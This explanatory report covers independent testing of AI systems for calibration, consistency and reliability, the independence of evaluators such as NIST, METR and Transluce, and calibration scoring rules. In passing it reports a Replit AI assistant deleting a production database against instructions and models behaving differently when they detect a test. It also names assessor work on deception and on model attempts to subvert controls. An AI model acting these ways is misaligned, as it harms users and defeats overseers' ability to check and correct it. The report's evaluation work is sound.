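# Independent testing of AI systems for calibration, uncertainty and reliability

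## What accuracy leaves out

Independent testing of an AI system means that someone other than its developer examines its performance. The most familiar result is accuracy, the share of cases in which the system's output is correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. NIST writes in *SI measurement and evaluation* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the agency's current term for AI) that these have typically measured accuracy and robustness, meaning performance that holds up when conditions change. But accuracy is an average, and people who rely on a system deal with one output at a time. They also need to know which outputs to doubt and whether the system will keep performing as it did in the test.

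Two systems can answer the same 100 questions and get the same 80 right but report different levels of confidence. System A might attach 95% confidence to every answer, while System B attaches 95% to some and 50% to the rest.

| | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, marked 95% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System B, marked 95% | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| System B, marked 50% | 34 | 17 | 17 |

The two systems are equally accurate. Suppose a person has time to check 34 answers and corrects every error they find. With System B, they can check the 34 answers marked 50%, which removes 17 errors and leaves three. System A doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong, so they pick 34 at random, find about seven errors and leave about 13. Getting down to three errors with System A would take about 85 checks.

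### Confidence and what it is good for

Confidence here means the probability that a system assigns to its own output being correct. A language model may state it as a percentage when asked, or an engineer may compute it from numbers inside the system. Confidence in this sense is separate from tone, because a chatbot can phrase a guess as firmly as a fact. Each output comes with its own confidence before anyone knows whether it is right, while accuracy describes a batch of outputs after someone has marked them.

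A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. System A is overconfident by 15 percentage points, since it gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. System B is almost exactly calibrated at both of its confidence levels.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. System B scores about 0.82, while System A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

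A system can easily have calibration without discrimination. If System A labeled every answer 80%, its actual success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the labels would not help the person who can make only 34 checks choose which answers to check. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days would also be calibrated if they announced a 30% chance of rain every morning. That figure is the base rate, which is how common the event is among all cases, and it contains no information specific to that day.

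It is just as easy to produce discrimination without calibration. If System B's labels were changed from 95% and 50% to 99% and 90%, the answers would keep their order, so discrimination would stay the same, but a user who took 90% at face value would accept 34 answers of which half are wrong. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because anyone with a record of past results can look up how often answers labelled 90% were right and correct for it. A record doesn't help with the relabelled System A, which gives every answer the same number.

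Calibration and discrimination have also changed differently in real systems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models, both on simulated customer-service tasks and on general research and file-handling tasks. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research and file-handling tasks, where it had got worse in some of the newest models. Measuring only calibration would have missed this difference.

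Abstention turns confidence into a decision: the system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, because of uncertainty. Low confidence alone does not do this, since the user still receives the answer with a small number beside it. If System B's designers set it to abstain whenever confidence falls below 60%, it will answer 66 questions and get 63 right, or about 95%. A marker who simply counts right answers out of 100 will record a drop from 80 to 63. (A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request on grounds of policy is not abstaining in this sense; uncertainty has nothing to do with it.)

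### Running the test again, and changing the conditions

Everything so far came from a single run. A single accuracy figure doesn't measure consistency, which is similar behaviour when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions. A system that averages 80 correct answers out of 100 might fail the same 20 questions in every run. Or it might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, in which case it would get only about 33 of the 100 right in all five of five runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Rabanser's group on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark testing, explains that fixed failures on an identifiable set of tasks permit targeted remedies, while failures that vary from run to run do not. A consistent system can still be incorrect, because it may give the same wrong answer every time.

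Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change, for example when a request is worded differently, a database returns its records in another format, or a tool stops responding. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". A system that handles only one of these phrasings is not robust, even if it handles that one identically a thousand times.

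Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It is often confused with robustness, which is how well the system performs despite that difference. The two example systems show that some shifts are more harmful than others. Suppose that in use the hard questions, those System B marks 50%, make up 70 of every 100 instead of 34. Accuracy falls to about 64% for both systems. System B's labels are still accurate, because its answers are still right about 95% of the time at the upper level and half the time at the lower one. System A, with its repaired label of 80%, is overconfident again, even though nobody has changed it. A more harmful shift would be the arrival of a new kind of question that System B marks 95% and mostly gets wrong. The labels themselves would then be wrong, and nothing in the output would reveal it.

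Reliability, the broadest of these terms, means dependable performance over repeated use, including consistency, robustness and failure that users can predict. The standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose definition NIST adopts, define it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. That wording comes from engineering, where a pump either runs or stops. An AI system that is wrong on one case in five does not perform "without failure", so its reliability depends heavily on how predictable its errors are. The severity of errors also matters, and accuracy does not measure it. Rabanser and colleagues point to an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An accuracy score would count that the same as an answer in the wrong format.

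Higher accuracy does not automatically bring reliability. The problem would disappear at perfect accuracy, since a system with no errors has no wrong answers to separate from right ones and no inconsistency to measure. But across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy climbed, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the general ones. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of going about a task. The researchers acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow base for a claim about AI in general.

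### Which thing is under test, and when

A test result applies to the particular model or system tested, and reports often leave unclear which it was. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" ambiguous and inconsistent. It proposes definitions for present-day neural networks that are simple to apply. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure that arranges them). A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes much the same distinction, describing models as essential components of AI systems that need additions, such as a user interface, to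 become systems.

The components added to a model can change its behaviour a good deal. A bank that uses a language model for its help desk will add standing instructions, a search through its own documents, tools for altering accounts and perhaps a rule that sends doubtful cases to staff. Any of these may shift accuracy, confidence or consistency. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese court case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues ran each set of tasks with a single "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools, and they warn that another scaffold could produce a qualitatively different reliability profile. A buyer therefore cannot infer a help desk's reliability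 from the test score of the model it uses.

The timing of tests matters as well. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, recommends testing throughout a system's life. Testers check the assumptions behind the data and measurements during design, assess the model during development, and validate the complete system in its setting before release, including its integration with other software and its users' experience. Once the system is in operation, they monitor it, track errors and incidents, and have subject experts recalibrate it.

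These stages differ in what a tester can know. In development, the tester usually has an answer key and the developer can still change the model. Before release, the system is complete, but the test cases only imitate real use, and NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Once the system is in use, the cases are real, but the right answers may come late or never. A hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was correct, and a bank that turns down a loan may never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

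A pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme suggests how much the type of test can change the result. NIST (2025) tested applications in three ways: with a fixed list of prompts; by "red teaming", in which people tried to make the application break its rules; and in field testing, in which people used it as they might in ordinary life. Scores for validity and reliability ran up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field, while an application meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in the field. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the fixed lists had only eight prompts for the meal planner and three for the television application. Still, compared with the field results, the fixed prompts alone would have overstated the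 meal planner's risk and understated the television application's. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number for performance is "often insufficient" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

### Who needs the measures

The most direct user of a confidence score is the person looking at an output, who must accept it, check it or escalate it to someone better placed to judge. That choice depends first on discrimination, meaning that confidence tends to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Calibration matters when the stakes vary. A clerk may accept an answer at 90% confidence if an error would mean an extra phone call and refuse it if an error could lose someone their house, but this is only sound if about 90% of the answers given at that confidence are correct.

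Managers who decide whether to deploy a system need to know how much of the work can go ahead without human review. A person who reviews each output, as a programmer does with suggested code, catches some of the failures, but there is no such check when the output is itself the final action. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Consistency, robustness and the severity of the worst failures matter more to these managers than to the clerk.

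Buyers are in the weakest position because they acquire a system that somebody else built. NIST notes that the developer may not be open about the risk measures it used, or may have used measures that do not match the buyer's own. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST published in August 2026, describes a method for tailoring tests to an organisation's own purposes. NIST sought comments from readers of evaluation reports, including procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as researchers and technical staff.

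On paper, official guidance already puts these properties first. NIST's risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and fairness. "Valid" means that objective evidence confirms the system meets the requirements of its intended use. The framework also calls for a demonstration that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, with its limits documented. NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House ordered it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes do not affect this requirement.

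Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, yield one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment. Rabanser's group told NIST that benchmark evaluations focus "almost exclusively" on capability. The group was promoting its own alternative, but Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found a similar pattern in what developers had published about seven prominent models. Nearly all had results on the well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. In the matching table for safety, fairness, security and factuality, most entries were empty, and only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the benchmarks. None of those benchmarks mainly tests calibration or consistency, so the table is indirect evidence about how developers report those properties. Stanford HAI adds that developers do test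 such properties internally but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

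## What makes an evaluation independent

Developers rarely publish calibration, uncertainty and reliability results in a comparable form, so outsiders have to run their own tests. An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests a system it did not build and controls the design or conduct of the test. An evaluator can meet that definition even if the developer pays it, decides what it can see and cuts material from its draft report. It is more useful to ask separately who pays, who chooses the test, who holds the data, how much of the system the evaluator can see, and who can block or edit the report, though few evaluators do well on all five.

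### Who pays and who chooses the test

The consultancy Accenture is a clear example of an evaluator paid by a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and Accenture has a further reason because part of its business is helping companies and governments deploy AI.

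In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that no frontier AI company own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Under these terms, a company can still pay evaluators a flat fee.

Working for free doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with future access, since an evaluator that wants the developer to invite it back has something to lose from a harsh report. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises a related concern about METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models. METR has disclosed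 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. That is a reasonable standard, but it would be hard to apply in a field where evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool.

Different people may choose the topic of a test and its method. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams that apply their own methods to early versions of a model. But OpenAI coordinated the work on GPT-5, and the areas it lists are long-running autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory experiments, and cyberattacks. A team in that position can decide how to test for deception, but calibration isn't among the listed areas.

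### Test data the developer has not seen

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions on a subject, and 50 of the 100 questions in a test have leaked. The model recalls the answers to all 50 and gets 30 of the other 50 right, for a score of 80%. If its confidence is 80% on every answer, it looks perfectly calibrated. In use, where nothing has leaked, its confidence is still 80% but it is right only 60% of the time.

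Evaluators can help keep a test independent by keeping its questions secret, but the degree of secrecy varies. Sending private questions to a commercial model over the internet puts them on the developer's servers. In an earlier NIST contest on detecting from Bluetooth signals whether two phones had been too close for too long, researchers downloaded the evaluation questions and uploaded their systems' outputs for scoring, so NIST kept only the answers secret.

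NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the data in an environment closed to outsiders. NIST then publishes each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty. It treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

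NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks so far, all of which involve interpreting images. In the first, the model gives the probability that an image of measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons) shows two dots, one or none. In the second, it assesses whether a set of genetic variants was called correctly, and in the third, whether three video frames show a public safety event. The results in NIST's *AITE Test Results* come from a single open-source example model from autumn 2025, and lower scores are better on every measure.

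| Task | Trials | Measure | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error of the probabilities | 0.27 |
| Genetic variants | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.56 |
| Public safety video | 3,000 | Weighted cost of the two error rates | 0.07 |

The two error rates are the share of true cases the model misses and the share of false ones it accepts. A coin toss would average 0.50 on the genetic task, so the example model did worse than chance. The video score is harder to interpret because it depends on the weights.

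AITE is still small. NIST will accept "a very limited number" of further tests and models in the first phase, a small number in the second and a large number in the third. The fourth phase is open-ended growth, and the eventual aim is hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The plan gives no dates for these phases, which depend on capacity and on how many people take part. In the questions and answers for *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST cautions against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

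Blind data removes only one source of inflated scores. An evaluator can still contaminate its own test by adjusting prompts until the score looks right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on this in its first best-practice document, *Best Practice*. The Network completed it in July 2026, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 and is meant for third-party evaluators. The Network recommends splitting the questions three ways: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator does not look at until the final run. It also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers.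 Keeping the questions secret does not solve another problem the Network raises, which is that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

### How much of the system the evaluator can see

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for every answer, and the best way to get one depends on the evaluator's access to the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who can read these probabilities might find 62% on answer B and 30% on answer C, and can use 62% as the model's confidence in B without asking the model for it. Only some commercial interfaces return token probabilities. The probabilities are also less useful for long answers, where a sentence can have a low probability merely because there are many ways to phrase the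 same claim.

An evaluator can instead ask the same question many times and measure confidence as the share of runs that give the same answer. This works through any interface but requires many runs. If the model gives an answer in about 80% of runs, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 60 runs, so a test of 1,000 questions needs about 60,000. The evaluator can use the same runs to measure consistency.

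The evaluator also needs to know the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A public chatbot usually fixes these settings without showing them. The Network notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how the provider batches requests, and two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. An outsider who gets inconsistent answers may be unable to tell whether the model or the service is responsible. Only the developer can offer unreleased settings and versions, such as a model without its safeguards or a version from partway through training. Without these, outsiders cannot find out whether a late stage of training damaged the model's calibration.

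Someone with only the public interface can still run many tests. They can ask for a percentage confidence with each answer and check its calibration and discrimination, count how often the system declines to answer, and repeat or reword questions. University researchers largely work this way, as in the Princeton study of agents. So do commercial benchmarkers such as Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience test penalises wrong answers but not abstentions.

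Other questions require more access. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, it had access through a programming interface and a little extra information from the company. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities because it didn't have enough hard tasks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works towards an answer. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for going further. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Testing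 the finished model from outside would miss both this earlier use and the company's procedures.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October 2026. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

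METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but cannot check the reasoning. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the material could speed up other AI developers and refused to give it to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

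Access revealed information that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that can publish such a disagreement has real independence, even with most of its evidence blacked out.

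OpenAI's terms are stricter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details one agreement. For six weeks, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected evaluations that OpenAI runs for deception and similar behaviour. They may also use some of their own tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*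 (2026) describes a longer placement, with six people for four months and a similar right to explain the work's limits publicly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce says it does not have that. Many safety researchers told the broadcaster NPR that the programme fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees about the shortfall but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

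Different kinds of evaluator give up different parts of independence. The entries for universities and commercial benchmarkers describe the usual arrangement, but individual cases vary.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the test | What the evaluator sees | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AITE | NIST provides the infrastructure | Data providers, with NIST selecting | Outputs of submitted models | NIST |
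| University group | Research funders | The researchers | Public interface | The researchers |
| Commercial benchmarker | Its customers, who may include developers | The benchmarker | Public interface | The benchmarker |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce, within an agreed scope | Internal models, evaluations and transcripts | OpenAI, in part |

Evaluators with deeper access tend to have less freedom to publish, because the developer controls what is worth examining inside the company and sets conditions before granting access.

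### The case for leaving testing to developers

A developer can fairly say that outsiders see less of the system and understand it less well than its own engineers, who know what went into the training and which instructions produce the model's best results. An outsider who writes a poor prompt may record a failure that the prompt caused. The Network therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty set-up, but it makes evaluators rely on the figures they are supposed to be checking.

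Security is another reason to limit access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes that no sensitive information got out. Having assessors work on the developer's premises, using the developer's machines, partly addresses this risk.

The case for needing inside access is weaker for testing calibration and consistency than for finding hidden dangers. A bank's customers use the finished AI help desk, with its prompts, filters and settings, so an outsider who tests that same help desk measures the confidence customers will see. The outsider can find a bad result without inside knowledge, though that knowledge would help to explain and fix it.

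Voluntary participation is the harder problem. A developer that expects a poor score can decline to submit its model to AITE, so a public table of results may make the field look better than it is. Evaluators can test released models without asking the developer, but not internal ones. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would at least end developers' control over the payment.

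The White House has applied some pressure. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump, and on 3 December they agreed the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. The accord is nonbinding and carries no penalty for a missed date. An auditor hired by the company also starts with the same weakness as Accenture.

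### Whether anyone has to measure calibration

None of these schemes requires developers to have their models' calibration or reliability measured. The White House deadlines concern safety monitoring, and the contents of the January control standards are not yet known. The assessors at OpenAI are looking for deception and for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. METR's autumn work at Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up research. The assessors with the deepest access are therefore mostly studying other questions, while university groups and benchmarkers measure calibration from outside.

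The Network asks evaluators to run each question several times and to report error bars, both of which would help anyone studying consistency. But it tells them to check calibration only for the grader that marks the answers, which is often itself a language model. It leaves agents to other guidance. It also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be reproducible. This requirement applies to the test rather than the model, so a reproducible test can still find that a model is inconsistent.

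AITE comes closest to measuring calibration, in one of its three tasks. The genetic and video tasks score decisions, so they penalize a hesitant error as much as a confident one. The quantum-dot task scores probabilities by their squared distance from an expert's label, so it penalizes confident errors more. If NIST averages over the three probabilities and each image has a single correct label, a model that always gave each state a probability of one third would score 0.22. The example model did worse, scoring 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.30). Even this score combines calibration with discrimination in one number. The evaluation plan for NIST's older Bluetooth contest explicitly named "system-calibrated performance" among the things NIST set out to measure.

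## Calibration and how it is measured

NIST's quantum-dot score runs calibration and discrimination together, and much of the craft of measuring calibration lies in getting them apart again. Formally, a system is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

where the bar means "given that". The same definition covers forecasts of outside events, with "it rained" in place of "correct".

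No test can check this equation directly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that confidence runs on a continuous scale while a test has a finite number of items. There may be just one answer with confidence 0.8137, and whether it is right is very little evidence of how often answers with that confidence are right. Every practical measure therefore has to pool answers, and many of the disputes are about how to pool them.

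### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Weather forecasters worked on the problem long before computer scientists did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not encourage "hedging", or announcing something other than what the forecaster believed. Brier proposed the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Brier also sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability and compared each band with how often it rained. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts in the top band, 80–100%, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale, which is now called recalibration.

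In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how much of a Brier score comes from poor calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), then proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. The theorem applies to any infinite series of days that someone picks without seeing the outcomes. Dawid found this troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a consistent one would have to dismiss all evidence of their own miscalibration. This is also a decent argument for having someone other than the forecaster measure calibration.

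Guo and colleagues made calibration a popular subject in machine learning. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.85 percentage points. ResNet, a newer 110-layer design, was more accurate, but its gap was 16.53 points, nearly all of it overconfidence. Training probably caused this by rewarding the network for putting high probability on the right label. Once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. During part of one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

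*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined image models newer than those in *On Calibration* and found that a network's structure affects calibration more than its size does, according to Lane (2025) in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Some of the newest designs were among the best calibrated. *On Calibration* had linked greater size to worse calibration, and people still repeat this as a general law, although the later results don't support it.

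### One hundred conjectures

A recent study is small enough to work through by hand. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give each one a probability of success. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model made its forecasts on 12 August 2026, and by 1 September models from the same family had attempted all 100 conjectures.

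The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty statements. The model had correctly answered two of those five as worded, but only because the wording left out a condition that the original problem needed. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, with proofs formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Its average forecast was 0.617, so it would have solved about 54 if its forecasts had been well calibrated.

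Khaitan and colleagues grouped the forecasts into five bands to measure calibration. The last column here shows each band's gap multiplied by its share of the 87 problems.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
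| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with the average forecast in each band on the horizontal axis and the share solved on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. All five points here are well below it. The diagram can mislead because it doesn't show how many items each point represents. The point at the far right, with a forecast of 0.9 and a success rate of zero, represents a single conjecture.

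Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the picture into one number by averaging the gaps, with each band counted according to how many items it holds:

ECE = sum over bands of (items in band ÷ all items) × (size of the gap)

The weighted gaps add up to 0.513 before rounding, so the model's forecasts differed from its success rate by about 51 percentage points on average.

### Scoring every forecast

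ECE judges forecasts in groups. The Brier score judges them one at a time, taking the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The failed forecast of 0.9 costs 0.81, while a success forecast at 0.85 costs about 0.02. The average over the 87 problems is 0.351. (Brier's original version also counted the squared error on "no rain", so its figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

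That is much worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by saying 50% every time. Saying 10.3% every time, the rate at which the model succeeded, would have scored about 0.093. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but the comparison depends little on hindsight, because any fixed forecast from zero to about 61% would have beaten the model.

The Brier score meets Brier's demand about hedging because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of success is q but announces p. The expected score is

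q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last part, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 60% would do best by announcing 100%.

Murphy's split shows where the 0.351 comes from. The original derivation was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same events. Start with the model's forecasts, each rounded to the average of its band. They score 0.350. Next, replace every forecast with the share of problems solved in its band, so that all 42 problems in the lowest band get 0.048. Calibration is now perfect by construction, and the score drops to 0.083. Last, give every problem the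 overall success rate of 0.103, which scores 0.093. Two subtractions do the rest:

- The calibration term is 0.350 − 0.083 = 0.267. This is the cost of wrong numbers, and it equals the average squared gap across the bands.
- Resolution is 0.093 − 0.083 = 0.010. This is the benefit of sorting problems into bands that differ in success rate.
- The outcome variance is 0.093, or 0.103 × 0.897. It depends on the problems and their outcomes, whatever the forecasts were.

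Brier score = 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350

The missing 0.001 comes from rounding forecasts to their band averages, as Siegert explains. Miscalibration accounts for about three-quarters of the model's bad score. Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", a word engineers use differently. Even if every forecast were perfectly recalibrated, the model's ability to sort the problems, called resolution, would improve on a constant forecast by only 0.010.

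The log score is another proper scoring rule, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. A failure after a 50% forecast of success scores 0.69. The failure at 90% scores 2.30, because the model had given failure only a 10% chance. With band averages used in place of individual forecasts, the model's average score is about 0.9, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for always saying 10.3%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. That severity may suit a system whose confident errors are intolerable, but it is risky when the answer key contains errors because, as Lane warns, one wrongly marked item can dominate the result.

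### Did the model at least know which ones?

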